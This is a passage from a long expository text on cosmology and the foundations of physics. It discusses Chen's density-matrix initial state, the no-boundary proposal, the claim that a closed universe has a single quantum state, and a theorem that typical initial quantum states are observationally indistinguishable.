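Physicists normally use a density matrix for a system whose wave function they don't know, or one that is entangled with something else. Neither use fits the universe here, because Chen denies that it has an unknown wave function and nothing exists outside it for it to be entangled with. So his proposal requires what he calls Density Matrix Realism, the view that a density matrix can be the complete and objective quantum state of the universe. Wallace calls this interpretation contentious.

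Chen (2022), in *The Wentaculus*, answers the complaint that this adds too much to the world. Both views hold that the universe has exactly one quantum state, and they differ only over which states are possible. The new theory also needs one fewer postulate, because with only one possible initial state, the Statistical Postulate has nothing to assign probabilities to. If almost all wave functions in the subspace lead to rising entropy, then so does almost all of the density matrix.

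The proposal works with each of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics, but Albert has raised a difficulty for the Bohmian one. If a particle's state is an even mixture of moving left and moving right, the density-matrix version of Bohm's theory implies that the particle stands still, yet a measurement would record it as moving. Chen replies that the calculation must include the measuring device. Once the device has recorded "left", only the left-moving part of the density matrix affects the particle, which actually moves left.

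Others object that the same trick would work in classical physics if we took a probability distribution over microstates to be the real state of the world. Chen answers that the distribution would soon spread over many different large-scale histories, giving a classical many-worlds theory unless someone added random collapses. This is a good reason not to do it classically, but it also shows why the quantum description is simple. On the many-worlds view, the density matrix is short to describe because, loosely speaking, it contains everything that could have followed from any wave function in the subspace. Singling out one history in full detail can still require the roughly $10^{88}$ bits that would have specified the microstate, now as information locating that history.

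### Only one possible history

A deterministic theory usually permits many histories, one for each initial state. Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, uses Penrose's term "strongly deterministic" for a theory whose fundamental laws permit exactly one history. The many-worlds version of Chen's theory is strongly deterministic if the Initial Projection Hypothesis is a law, because the laws then fix both the first state and everything that follows. Laplace's demon could deduce the history of every branch from those laws alone, without needing to know the positions of all things at some instant.

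The demon's deduction would be of limited use to anyone living in a branch. They still would not know which branch they were in, and would have to predict the results of experiments using the usual quantum probabilities.

Neither the Bohmian version nor the collapse version is strongly deterministic. The Bohmian version fixes the history of the quantum state but leaves the particles' initial positions open, and the collapse version has random events.

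Any deterministic theory can be made strongly deterministic just by adding its exact initial state to the laws. For example, someone could add a list of a thousand random colours to Rule 30 and call the list a law. Chen objects that fundamental laws should be simple, and such a list is not. Rule 30 with one black cell is simple enough, and he thinks his own theory is the first realistic one that is. He notes that the no-boundary proposal also picks out a unique wave function, but he is unsure whether Hartle and Hawking meant it as a simple law.

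Penrose considered ordinary many-worlds quantum mechanics already strongly deterministic, since one wave function fixes all the branches. Chen rejects this because the Schrödinger equation permits many initial wave functions. Tegmark's universe would meet Chen's standard only if a law fixed its simple initial state.

### Weak and fuzzy versions

Macrostates have no natural boundaries. In the box of gas, 51 percent is no better a boundary than 51.001 percent, and two subspaces that differ this slightly explain melting ice equally well. Chen (2019) therefore distinguishes three versions of his hypothesis in *Time's Arrow in a Quantum Universe*.

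| Version | Initial subspace | Initial density matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | One exact subspace | Unique |
| Weak | Any one from a definite set | One for each subspace in the set |
| Fuzzy | Any suitable one, with no sharp limit on what is suitable | No definite set of candidates |

In all three versions, choosing a subspace determines the density matrix, which Chen calls conditional uniqueness. This makes the Statistical Postulate unnecessary. But the weak and fuzzy versions permit more than one initial state, so under them the many-worlds theory is no longer strongly deterministic.

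Chen thinks an exact macrostate boundary is more reasonable for a density matrix than for a wave function. Moving the boundary slightly would not affect what happens in a universe with a wave function, as long as the wave function was still inside. But it would change Chen's density matrix, and with it the branches or the paths of Bohmian particles, so the boundary would resemble a constant of nature.

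An exact boundary, like an exact constant, might have no finite description. The weak version avoids this problem if some of the permitted subspaces are simple. Choosing one from a list of a million adds only about 20 bits, so the initial state can still have a short description even when the laws don't uniquely determine it.

### A single wave function instead

Wallace arrives at an initial state with a short description without assuming Density Matrix Realism. He says cosmology's best current candidate for the initial state is the Bunch-Davies vacuum at the start of inflation. This is a single wave function, not a macrostate with vague boundaries. Wallace expects its description to fit on a T-shirt along with the Standard Model.

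Physicists have tried alternatives to the vacuum, such as a state with some initial heat, and none fits the microwave background better. But Wallace acknowledges that physicists first adopted the vacuum largely for convenience, that inflation has serious critics, and that nobody knows what came before inflation. Small local changes to the vacuum would probably be undetectable today. Wallace rejects them because he prefers simplicity, just as he rejects undetectable violations of the laws in remote corners of space. This leaves open whether observation could ever single out one initial state.

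Wallace's proposal also needs quantum randomness to supply all the probabilities that the Statistical Postulate used to provide. This is plausible for a gas, where collisions quickly magnify quantum uncertainty, but, as he admits, it is less obvious for the motions of stars in a galaxy.

### Whether the initial state can grow with the universe

In *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past*, Matusch (2024) tries to prove that the exact initial state must be short. He first suggests that low entropy depends on how observers group microstates. In a gas at equilibrium, one can always pick out the atoms that happen to be on the left, and those atoms will then spread through the box. Similarly, the universe may have begun in an ordinary high-entropy state, and we may be observers who pick out a convenient part of it.

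Matusch replies that this could explain low entropy only in our neighbourhood. Suppose a hundred planets each have a box of 10,000 numbered particles, set up independently. A list of numbers that picks out particles on the left in one box will almost certainly not do so in the others. We see the same arrow of time wherever we look, though our existence requires it only nearby. This is a strong argument against a randomly chosen initial state.

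His next argument is weaker. He supposes that the state of the universe is a string of $N$ bits, that the law is deterministic and reversible, and that some measure of entropy is lowest at the initial state $X_0$. He claims that a program for this measure must contain $X_0$, as in the formula $|X - X_0|$. If $X_0$ were arbitrary, the program would be about $N$ bits long, and a computer that measured entropy would have to be larger than the universe. Since we can measure entropy with short programs, he concludes that the Kolmogorov complexity of $X_0$ doesn't grow with $N$.

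Many microstates can share the minimum entropy, so it is a mistake to treat the minimum as a single microstate. Suppose a gas has $n$ particles and it takes 40 bits to record the position and velocity of each. A short program can calculate the entropy by counting the particles in each half of the box. The entropy is lowest when all the particles are on the left, but this fixes only one bit per particle. A typical state of this kind still takes about $39n$ bits to describe. The gas then spreads out as Matusch requires.

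Low entropy does set an upper limit on complexity. One can always describe a microstate by describing its macrostate and giving its number on a list of the members, so

$$K(X_0) \lesssim K(\text{macrostate}) + \log_2 W$$

If each cubic metre of the early universe had the same entropy, the last term grows in proportion to the universe's volume. Matusch's reasoning therefore supports a short description of the initial macrostate but not of the initial microstate.

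A short description does not imply low entropy either. If a deterministic universe started in a simple microstate, its microstate today would still have a short description, even though its entropy would be much higher.

### Earman's doubts

In a 2006 critique, the philosopher John Earman called the Past Hypothesis "not even false", arguing that the entropy of the very early universe is not well defined. Boltzmann's formula for entropy requires a measure of the size of a set of possible states. In general relativity, the shape of space is part of the state, and physicists have no agreed measure for sets of such states. If Earman is right, Penrose's figure of one part in $10^{10^{123}}$ has no exact meaning.

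In a comment on Preposterous Universe's *Latest Declamations about the Arrow of Time* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll argued that we know the early universe had low entropy, even without a rigorous definition of entropy, because it quickly evolved into something that looked very different. A system at equilibrium would not have done so. This shows that the beginning was special, but it doesn't give a number for the entropy.

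Wallace replies more thoroughly, reading Albert's Past Hypothesis as a placeholder for whatever initial state cosmologists eventually find. Cosmologists could describe that state without using the word "entropy", and the hypothesis would work even if entropy had no meaning that early. The Weyl curvature hypothesis and the Bunch-Davies vacuum both specify initial conditions without mentioning entropy. Chen's formula depends more on solving Earman's problem, because it requires a definite subspace with a finite dimension.

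Dorst accepts for the sake of argument that the Past Hypothesis is meaningful and does everything its defenders want, but denies that it is a law. He thinks laws are principles that help creatures like us infer a lot about the world from a little information, and that we don't need the Past Hypothesis for this. Moving it from the laws to the initial conditions wouldn't change the length of the total description, but the many-worlds theory would no longer be strongly deterministic.

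The arrow of time might not require a special beginning. In *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis*, Lazarovici and Reichert (2018) defend a proposal by Carroll and the physicist Jennifer Chen in which entropy has no maximum. Almost every history then has a point of lowest entropy, from which entropy rises in both directions of time, and observers on either side regard that point as lying in their past. Lazarovici and Reichert suggest that particles attracting one another under Newton's law of gravity might behave like this. In such a universe, melting ice would not be evidence that the state of lowest entropy was special, and that state could take as many bits to describe as any other.

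## Closed universes that may have only one possible state

The Past Hypothesis and Chen's Initial Projection Hypothesis both add a statement about the initial state to the laws. In 1983, James Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed computing the initial state from the laws instead. Their rule, the no-boundary proposal, applies to a closed universe, where space is finite but has no edge, like the surface of a ball but with one more dimension. Recent calculations suggest that a closed universe has only one possible quantum state, which would make a rule for choosing the initial state unnecessary.

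Nobody knows whether our universe is closed. Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal* that observations only set a minimum size for it. The space we can observe looks flat, but a small part of a very large closed universe would look flat too. If space is infinite, neither the no-boundary proposal nor the one-state result applies.

### A beginning without an edge

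In quantum gravity, the wave function of the universe assigns a number to every possible shape of space and arrangement of matter. It must satisfy the Wheeler-DeWitt equation, $\hat{H}\Psi = 0$, which replaces the Schrödinger equation when the system is a whole closed universe. This equation has many solutions. According to *Introductory Lectures on Quantum Cosmology* (1990), the physicist Bryce DeWitt hoped in 1967 that mathematical consistency alone would allow only one solution, but physicists have had to add a rule for choosing one.

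*James Burkett Hartle* (2025), a biographical memoir, traces the no-boundary rule to a workshop in Cambridge in June 1982. The participants mostly discussed inflation, which could not explain why the universe is so uniform without some assumption about how it began. Hartle and Hawking knew how to find the lowest-energy state of an ordinary system by treating time as another dimension of space and adding up all histories that start at rest in the distant past. For the universe, they added up histories that have no starting edge at all:

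$$\Psi[h,\phi] = \int \mathcal{D}g\,\mathcal{D}\phi\; e^{-S_E[g,\phi]/\hbar}$$

Here $h$ is the shape of space at one moment and $\phi$ is the matter in it. The integral covers every smooth four-dimensional geometry $g$ that has this space as its only boundary. $S_E$ is the action, the quantity from which physicists derive the laws, with time again treated as space. In *Quantum Cosmology* (2008), the geometry that contributes most to the integral is half of a four-dimensional sphere joined to an expanding universe. Hawking compared asking what came before the beginning to asking what lies south of the South Pole.

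The formula reuses the action, so it adds almost nothing to the length of the laws. Hartle often emphasised that it overcomes the usual division between dynamics and initial conditions. But the dynamics don't single out this rule. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) describes rival conditions that DeWitt, Alexander Vilenkin and Andrei Linde proposed for the same equation. Choosing one rule from such a short list adds only two or three bits to the description.

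Hartle also held that physicists could discover the initial condition only if it was simple. Nobody could find, or even write down, a state whose description would fill $10^{81}$ compact discs, as in his classical estimate. This is a good reason to try simple rules first, but it isn't evidence that the universe obeys one, since the true initial state may be impossible to discover. Even a simple initial condition may be undiscoverable, as the Rule 30 example with a distant second black cell showed.

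### The prediction of an empty universe

The no-boundary proposal is specific enough to make predictions, and on the traditional reading they are badly wrong. In the simplest closed universe, where space is the three-dimensional version of a sphere's surface, the probability that inflation starts at energy density $V$ is

$$P \propto \exp\left(\frac{24\pi^2}{V}\right)$$

in the natural units of gravity. $V$ is a tiny number in these units, so the exponent is enormous, and even a slightly lower $V$ is vastly more probable. But a low $V$ means that the field driving inflation starts near the end of its course, and inflation soon stops.

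Cosmologists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which multiplies all distances by about 2.7. Our universe needed at least about 60 e-folds, a total factor of about $10^{26}$, to look as flat as it does. In a simple model that Abdalla and colleagues work through, 60 e-folds are less probable than a few by a factor of about $e^{10^{12}}$. If the model includes dark energy, the most probable universe is empty from the start, and ours is less probable by a factor of about $e^{10^{123}}$.

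Page (2006), in *Boundary Conditions and Predictions of Quantum Cosmology*, credits the physicist Leonard Susskind with an argument that severely challenged the proposal. Excluding empty universes because nobody could observe them doesn't solve the problem. Abdalla and colleagues argue that even among universes with observers, nearly all the probability goes to those that contain almost nothing else, whereas we see other planets, stars and galaxies.

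Changing the shape of space may solve the problem. Godet (2026), in *Inflation and topology from the no-boundary state*, repeated the calculation for a torus, a space in which travelling far enough in a straight line along any of three directions leads back to the start. The probability is then proportional to $1/V$, without the exponential. The expected amount of inflation is at least about 250 e-folds, and the chance of more than 60 is at least 79 percent. However, a third shape contributes more to the sum than the torus does, and it has the same problem as the sphere. Godet's solution therefore needs the extra assumption that space is a torus, which takes very few bits to state but doesn't follow from the no-boundary rule.

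*Black Holes, Gravitational Waves and Space-Time Singularities Lemaitre Conference 2024* (2026) summarises another solution, by Thomas Hertog. He includes the observer in the calculation as a quantum system that holds a map of the microwave background. When the observer's map is detailed enough, the most probable history compatible with it switches abruptly from one with little inflation to one with a lot.

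### The dispute over what to add up

The sum over all geometries without an edge doesn't converge as it stands. Feldbrugge, Lehners and Turok (2017), in *No smooth beginning for spacetime*, argued that treating time as space gives a meaningless integral when the cosmological constant is positive. They instead kept time distinct from space and used Picard-Lefschetz theory, a method of rerouting an endlessly oscillating integral through the complex numbers so that it converges.

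They found the opposite sign in the exponent, which would remove the preference for short inflation. But they also found that fluctuations in the early universe would follow an upside-down bell curve, making large irregularities more probable than small ones. The early universe was far too smooth for that, which would rule the proposal out.

Defenders replied that the integral should follow a different route. In *No Rescue for the No Boundary Proposal* (2017), Feldbrugge and colleagues calculated that this route picks up extra contributions, which make the fluctuations uncontrolled again. Diaz Dorronsoro and colleagues then proposed integrating around a closed loop instead. *Inconsistencies of the New No-Boundary Proposal* (2018) objects that the loop includes geometries whose elapsed time is a complex number, and that it gives vastly different answers depending on which details of the geometry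 one leaves out.

Part of the trouble is that the original definition required the geometry both to shrink to zero size and to be smooth there. Smoothness fixes how fast the geometry grows from that point. Size and rate of growth are like position and momentum in quantum theory, so a sum over geometries can't fix both exactly. *Revisiting the no-boundary proposal with a scalar field* (2021) explores a version that requires only smoothness. In that version, the geometries that contribute most may not shrink to zero size, in which case the wave function no longer describes the creation of a universe. An earlier attempt along these lines, *Unstable no-boundary fluctuations from sums over regular metrics* (2018), still found unstable fluctuations.

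The critics' objections did not end the proposal. In *Review of the No-Boundary Wave Function*, Lehners (2023) sets out its consequences for inflation and describes it as a way to avoid the big bang singularity. Godet counts the observed pattern of fluctuations among its successes. A full statement of the proposal is longer than Hawking's 45 keystrokes, perhaps by a sentence or two, because it must also specify which geometries and which route to use.

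### Probabilities that all come out near one

In February 2026, Abdalla and colleagues found a different fault in the traditional calculation. Let $J$ be a complete description of space and matter at one moment. The probability of finding the universe in this condition is

$$P(J) = \frac{|G(J)|^2}{G(J^*,J)\;G(\varnothing)}$$

where $G(J)$ is the sum over geometries that end in $J$, $G(J^*,J)$ is the sum over geometries with two ends, $J$ and its mirror image, and $G(\varnothing)$ is the sum over geometries with no ends. Hartle and Hawking had assumed that the denominator was the same for every $J$, so only the numerator mattered.

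The denominator, $G(J^*,J)$, varies just as much as the numerator because the same geometries dominate both. These geometries consist of two separate pieces, one ending in $J$ and the other in its mirror image. Geometries that connect the two ends add only an exponentially small correction to the denominator, so $P(J)$ is almost exactly 1 for every closed universe, whether empty or full of galaxies.

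In quantum mechanics, each state is a direction in an abstract space, and the probability of finding one state when the system is in another is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The result means that states we thought were perpendicular all point in almost the same direction, so this rule would give each of them a probability near 1. Rival outcomes can't all be that likely, so the no-boundary proposal no longer predicts an empty universe, and it doesn't predict anything else either.

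Abdalla and colleagues don't accept that this describes reality, since it contradicts the most basic quantum experiments. One repair is to subtract the no-boundary part from every state, which makes different universes distinguishable again. But the no-boundary state would then have zero probability of containing any universe, so physicists would need a new rule for the initial state. Abdalla and colleagues worry that this could bring back the arbitrary choices the no-boundary proposal was meant to avoid.

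### The case for a single state

A system's Hilbert space is the space of all its possible quantum states. If that space has only one dimension, all state vectors lie along the same line and represent the same state.

*It from Bit* (Zhao, 2026) gives an intuitive reason to expect a closed universe to have only one possible state. According to the holographic principle, the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can hold. A closed universe has no boundary, so the limit is zero.

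Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025) present three main arguments in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, one of which concerns entanglement. Suppose something in a closed universe seems to be entangled with a system outside it. A formula developed for black holes gives the outside system's entropy as the smaller of two numbers, and for a closed universe one of them is always zero. The entropy is therefore zero, so the outside system isn't entangled with anything, which makes sense if the closed universe has only one state.

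Another argument takes a list of supposedly different states and makes a table $M$ of their inner products, which measure how far each pair overlaps. The states all point the same way exactly when

$$(\mathrm{Tr}\,M)^n = \mathrm{Tr}(M^n)$$

for every whole number $n$, where Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Two perfectly distinguishable states give a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For $n=2$, the left side is then 4 and the right side is 2. Two copies of one state give a table full of 1s, and both sides are 4. In gravity, computing either side means summing over every geometry that joins up the same set of boundaries, so the two sides are always equal.

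The remaining argument does not use such sums. Some universes with a negative cosmological constant have an exact equivalent in a theory without gravity. In that theory, the inner product of states $i$ and $j$ is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on $i$ and one that depends only on $j$. A table of inner products with this form can describe only one independent state.

Physicists disagree about how strong this evidence is. *Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (2025) calls the entanglement argument flawed and gives an example in which the entropy formula fails. *A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) aims to rigorously confirm a related argument about a state that seems to have two descriptions, one with a closed universe and one without. *A Holographic Map from AdS3 to CFT2* (2026) also finds a one-dimensional Hilbert space, though adding matter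 partly restores ordinary physics. In the simple model of *Boundary conditions and Hilbert spaces in no-roll quantum cosmology* (2026), the dimension is one or two, depending on how one defines the inner product.

The best-controlled calculations use toy universes with one or two dimensions, or with a negative cosmological constant. Our universe has three dimensions of space, and its cosmological constant appears to be positive. The sum over geometries may not be well defined in higher dimensions, which Zhao calls perhaps the weakest point of the approach.

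### Whether a unique state is a short one

If a closed universe has only one possible state, specifying it takes $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, whereas the Past Hypothesis leaves about $10^{88}$ bits unspecified for the visible universe. An agent who knew the laws would need no further information to determine the initial state. Every theory of a closed universe would fix the universe's state without an extra law like Chen's.

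This doesn't make the state short, because the information could be in the laws. Harlow and colleagues use a toy model in which the fundamental theory converts an apparent state of the universe, $|\psi\rangle$, into a single number:

$$V|\psi\rangle = \sqrt{d}\;\langle 0|O|\psi\rangle$$

$O$ is a fixed table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns that rotates the state, and $\langle 0|$ keeps one component of the result. The universe's only state is therefore one row of the table. Harlow and colleagues fill the table at random to see how a typical theory of this kind behaves. A random table almost certainly has no short description, and neither does the row. The real theory may have a short description, in which case its only state does too, but the one-state argument doesn't show that the theory has one.

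A similar problem arises if gravity has many "α-sectors", which are separate versions of the theory that never mix. Each sector has one state, but a description of our universe would also have to specify which sector is ours. Zhao suggests that there may be very many sectors, enough to encode everything that observers see. To an observer inside Zhao's toy universe, the no-boundary condition looks like a randomly chosen vector in a large Hilbert space. The no-boundary proposal can be stated in one line, but in any particular sector it would then produce a state with a very long description.

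### An observer inside

A universe with only one possible state seems incompatible with experience. Measurements have different outcomes, and people remember different things on different days, but a system with one state can't be in two different conditions. *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It* (2025) suggests that the one-state result applies only to a view from outside, from which all closed universes look the same.

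Harlow and colleagues likewise conclude that a closed universe cannot have an outside observer, and they change the rule for making predictions to include an observer inside it. Without this change, the toy model gives the correct overlap between two states when averaged over all possible tables, but in any one theory the error is about as large as the maximum possible overlap, so states with a particle in different places cannot be reliably told apart.

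They assume that the observer is classical, with states like the positions of a pointer, which survive contact with the surroundings. The new rule copies the pointer's position to an imaginary second observer outside the universe. The toy theory then turns each state of the matter under study into a state of the copy, not just a number. For two perfectly distinguishable states, the average squared error in their overlap falls to about

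$$e^{-S_{Ob}}$$

where $S_{Ob}$ is roughly the observer's entropy. An observer with a capacity of ten bits would make a typical error of $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 3 percent. With a hundred bits, the error would be about $10^{-15}$. Harlow and colleagues put $S_{Ob}$ at about $10^{24}$ for a human, so no human could ever notice the discrepancy.

The observer can therefore use ordinary quantum mechanics with a Hilbert space of dimension about $e^{S_{Ob}}$. For a human this corresponds to about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ bits, which is far more than anyone could record but negligible compared with $10^{88}$. A larger observer gets a more precise theory, up to the size at which its gravity would make the universe collapse.

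Harlow and colleagues also explain why the observer needs many possible states when the universe has only one. Each time observers learn something, they keep only the part of the universe's state that fits what they learned. The pattern in the microwave background came from quantum chance, but scientists in Europe and Asia see the same pattern because both groups are working with the part of the state that contains it. If the theory fixes the state of the whole universe, all the information about particular things, such as Angélica's record, is in what the observer knows.

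The copying step is an assumption, supported mainly by the sensible answers it gives in toy models. Zhao now argues that physicists don't need to change any rules for an expanding universe with a positive cosmological constant. On Zhao's account, the one-state result describes the collection of all closed universes from an outside view that involves only classical probabilities, and quantum mechanics exists only for observers inside. Zhao admits confusing the outside and inside views in earlier work.

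### Predictions from partial data

Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, make predictions without copying the observer. They write the universe's only state as a combination of ordinary configurations of space and matter, most of which would not satisfy the equations of quantum gravity by themselves. They then ask how probable each result is, given how the laboratory is set up and what a clock reads. Since a closed universe has no outside clock, they use a property of the universe itself, such as its size or the value of some field.

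The answer for result $X_i$ is its weight in the universe's state, divided by the total weight of all the alternatives:

$$\frac{P(X_i)}{\sum_j P(X_j)}$$

Nomura and Ugajin explicitly refuse to divide each weight by the separate gravitational norm $G(X_i,X_i)$. Abdalla and colleagues insist on dividing by it, which makes all their probabilities nearly equal to 1. The two papers appeared in the same month, and no experiment can decide between them. Nomura and Ugajin's choice yields ordinary physics, but their total includes the old no-boundary weight, so the preference for an empty universe could return unless other terms are larger. They discuss separately what a theory must be like for their method to give a realistic cosmology.

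The method works because observers have access to only a few of the universe's particles. The answer to a question about every particle would depend erratically on the microscopic details of the theory, but averaging over the particles an observer can't access suppresses the erratic part exponentially. An agent can therefore make reliable predictions from partial data, but the same averaging hides the details that would identify the true theory, and so the true state.

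### A closed universe with something outside

*Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (Geng, October 2026) constructs a closed universe that has more than one state, so the one-state conclusion does not apply to every closed universe. In this model, the universe is a membrane, or brane, in a space with one more dimension, and its matter is entangled with an outside system that has no gravity. The entanglement gives gravitons, the particles of gravity, a mass. It also produces a new field that acts as a set of rulers and clocks throughout the universe. Physical quantities defined relative to this field obey all the constraints of gravity, so the universe has many distinguishable states.

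Geng presents this as a physical version of Harlow and colleagues' proposal, with the real outside system replacing their imaginary copy, but leaves open whether every feature matches. Measuring the outside system's energy would be enough to detect events in the closed universe. There is no sign that we live in such a universe, and no experiment has found that gravitons have mass.

If a closed universe is entangled with an outside system, a complete description would have to include that system and their joint state. Geng's model doesn't require the joint state to be unique or to have a short description, so the initial conditions would again need to be specified. Some of them would concern the outside system, which observers inside the closed universe cannot visit.

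## A theorem that observation cannot pick out a typical initial quantum state

If a closed universe has only one possible quantum state, an agent that knows the laws has nothing left to learn about the initial state. If the laws allow many initial states, the agent has to find out from observation which one was actual. Chen and Tumulka (2024), in *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable*, assume that the universe began in some wave function $\Psi$ in the subspace $\mathcal{H}_0$ specified by the Past Hypothesis. They prove that, for almost every such $\Psi$, no observation would tell the agent more than a negligible amount about $\Psi$, even if the agent already knows the laws and the subspace. This limit would apply even to an observer outside the universe who could measure everything in it, including all the branches.

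### The theorem

Every wave function in $\mathcal{H}_0$ is a vector of length 1, so together they form the surface of a sphere with a huge number of dimensions. "Most" wave functions means those covering most of the surface, as measured by a uniform probability distribution. Averaging over the surface gives $\rho_0$, the density matrix of Chen's Initial Projection Hypothesis, which is the projection onto $\mathcal{H}_0$ divided by the subspace's dimension, $d_0$.

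Let $B$ be any observable, meaning a quantity that someone could measure, and let $\|B\|$ be the largest size its value can have. Choose any small fraction $\varepsilon$. Then for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the wave functions in the subspace,

$$\left|\langle\Psi|B|\Psi\rangle - \mathrm{tr}(\rho_0 B)\right| \le \frac{\|B\|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon d_0}}$$

The first term is the average result of measuring $B$ in the state $\Psi$, and the second is the same average for the subspace as a whole. When $d_0$ is very large, the right side is very small, so nearly all wave functions give nearly the same average result.

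The theorem also applies to the probabilities of experimental outcomes. Each outcome $z$ of any experiment corresponds to an operator $E_z$ whose expected value is the probability of $z$. No probability exceeds 1, so $\|E_z\|$ is at most 1. The probability of $z$ therefore differs from its average over the subspace by at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon d_0}$ for nearly all $\Psi$.

The proof is short. If $\Psi$ is a random point on the sphere, the variance of $\langle\Psi|B|\Psi\rangle$ is at most $\|B\|^2/d_0$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity lies more than $t$ from its average is at most its variance divided by $t^2$. Setting this upper limit equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives the theorem's bound. The proof assumes nothing about chaos, how the universe changes over time, or whether it is near equilibrium.

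### Why a large dimension makes states look alike

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It is absent in two dimensions. The wave function of a single spin is a combination of "up" and "down". If we pick this combination at random, the probability of measuring "up" is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so ten percent of the states give "up" a probability of at least 90 percent.

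With $N$ spins, the wave function has $2^N$ components, and the first spin is up in half of them. The probability of finding it up is the total weight of that half. Each weight is random, but a sum of very many random weights comes out close to its average, just as a long series of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. The typical deviation from 50 percent is $1/(2\sqrt{d_0+1})$:

| Number of spins | Dimension $d_0$ | Typical deviation from a probability of 0.5 |
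|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.016 |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ |

This would not happen if each spin had its own separate random state. There would then still be a 10 percent chance that the first spin was in a state at least 90 percent likely to point up. But states in which the spins are separate make up a vanishingly small share of the total, and in nearly all the others the spins are highly entangled. Reimann and Nessi (2025), in *Similarities and differences of typicality in quantum and classical systems*, doubt that entanglement is the cause, because the same bound holds for a single oscillator moving along a line. They attribute the effect to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

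### What an observation can reveal

Chen and Tumulka use $d_0 = 10^{10^{80}}$ as an example for the universe, based on an estimate of $10^{80}$ particles. The entropy estimate given earlier implies a larger dimension, about $10^{10^{88}}$, which would make the limits stricter.

An outcome counts as 90 percent reliable for telling two states apart if its probability differs between them by at least 90 percentage points. For a single spin, the outcome "up" is 50 percent reliable for a quarter of all pairs of states. In a space of dimension $10^{100}$, which is tiny compared with $\mathcal{H}_0$, any given outcome is 50 percent reliable for at most $3.2 \times 10^{-99}$ of the pairs.

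An unreliable clue can still be useful. If an outcome has a probability of 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, seeing it favours A by a factor of 3. Chen and Tumulka prove that for nearly all pairs this factor lies between

$$1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon^3 d_0}} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{\varepsilon^3 d_0}}$$

provided that the outcome's average probability over the subspace is greater than $\varepsilon$.

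That condition matters because very improbable outcomes occur. Any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, yet every run of a thousand tosses produces one. So $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than the probability of any record that observers could plausibly make. All the computers in the world can store about $10^{26}$ bytes, so they cannot distinguish as many as $10^{10^{30}}$ outcomes. Chen and Tumulka therefore choose $\varepsilon = 10^{-10^{31}}$. Outcomes rarer than this have a combined probability below $10^{-9 \times 10^{30}}$, so observers can ignore them. Even with such a small $\varepsilon$, the dimension is so large that the factor differs from 1 by only about $10^{-5 \times 10^{79}}$.

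The same holds for an agent who uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent starts with the uniform distribution and sees outcome $z$. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability density at each wave function $\psi$ by

$$f(\psi) = \frac{\langle\psi|E_z|\psi\rangle}{\mathrm{tr}(\rho_0 E_z)}$$

The theorem implies that the numerator and denominator of this fraction are almost equal for nearly every $\psi$. If $d_0 > \varepsilon^{-5}$, then $f$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of 1 for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the wave functions, and the probability of any set of wave functions rises by at most $3\varepsilon$ or falls by at most $2\varepsilon$. With Chen and Tumulka's numbers, $\varepsilon^{-5}$ is $10^{5 \times 10^{31}}$, which is far below $d_0$. For a single spin, by contrast, seeing "up" raises the density of some states by a factor of almost 2 and lowers that of others almost to zero.

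If $\Psi$ is typical, hardly any of the information in a long record is about $\Psi$. On the many-worlds view, nearly all of it is locating information, which identifies the observer's branch.

The agent could learn more from a measurement with $d_0$ possible outcomes, each with an average probability of $1/d_0$. After such a measurement, $f$ would be below 0.29 for a quarter of the wave functions and above 1.38 for another quarter. But writing down the outcome would take about $3 \times 10^{80}$ bits, or several for every particle in the visible universe.

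### Why repeating the experiment does not help

Physicists normally measure a small difference in probability by repeating an experiment many times. To do that here, they would need many copies of the universe, all with the same initial wave function. With far more than $d_0^2$ copies, they could determine $\Psi$ approximately.

Repeating an experiment inside one universe is different, because the whole series counts as one large experiment with one long outcome, to which the theorem already applies.

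Chen and Tumulka clarify this with an argument about records. The arrangement of matter at a given time records everything people know at that time, for example as ink in journals. The probability that matter has any particular arrangement is the expected value of an operator in the state $\Psi$, so it is almost the same for nearly all $\Psi$. The argument applies to every telescope and every series of measurements, however long.

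The argument works for each of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics, although Chen and Tumulka have reservations about whether probabilities make sense on the many-worlds view. In Bohmian mechanics, the exact paths of all the particles might contain more information about $\Psi$, but observers can't measure a path without disturbing it. In a collapse theory, observers can learn a lot about the present wave function because collapses have reshaped it to match what they see, but they still learn almost nothing about the initial wave function.

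### Knowing the states in advance

For almost any two given wave functions, some measurement separates them almost perfectly. Two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and quantum mechanics allows a measurement that distinguishes perpendicular states. To test for a particular state $\Psi_A$, one can measure the operator $|\Psi_A\rangle\langle\Psi_A|$. The result is certain to be "yes" if the state is $\Psi_A$, but the probability of "yes" averaged over the subspace is only $1/d_0$.

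This doesn't contradict the theorem. Most pairs of states can be separated by a measurement chosen for that pair, but no single measurement separates most pairs. Someone who doesn't already know $\Psi_A$ can't design the test for it, and a test for a wrongly guessed state would almost certainly give "no", which rules out almost nothing.

Nothing similar holds in classical mechanics. A classical microstate gives every outcome a probability of either 0 or 1, so learning whether a certain gas particle is in the left half of its box rules out half the microstates, and further observations rule out more. Likewise, in the Rule 30 example with a random start, each recorded cell ruled out half the possible starts, though new unknown cells kept becoming relevant.

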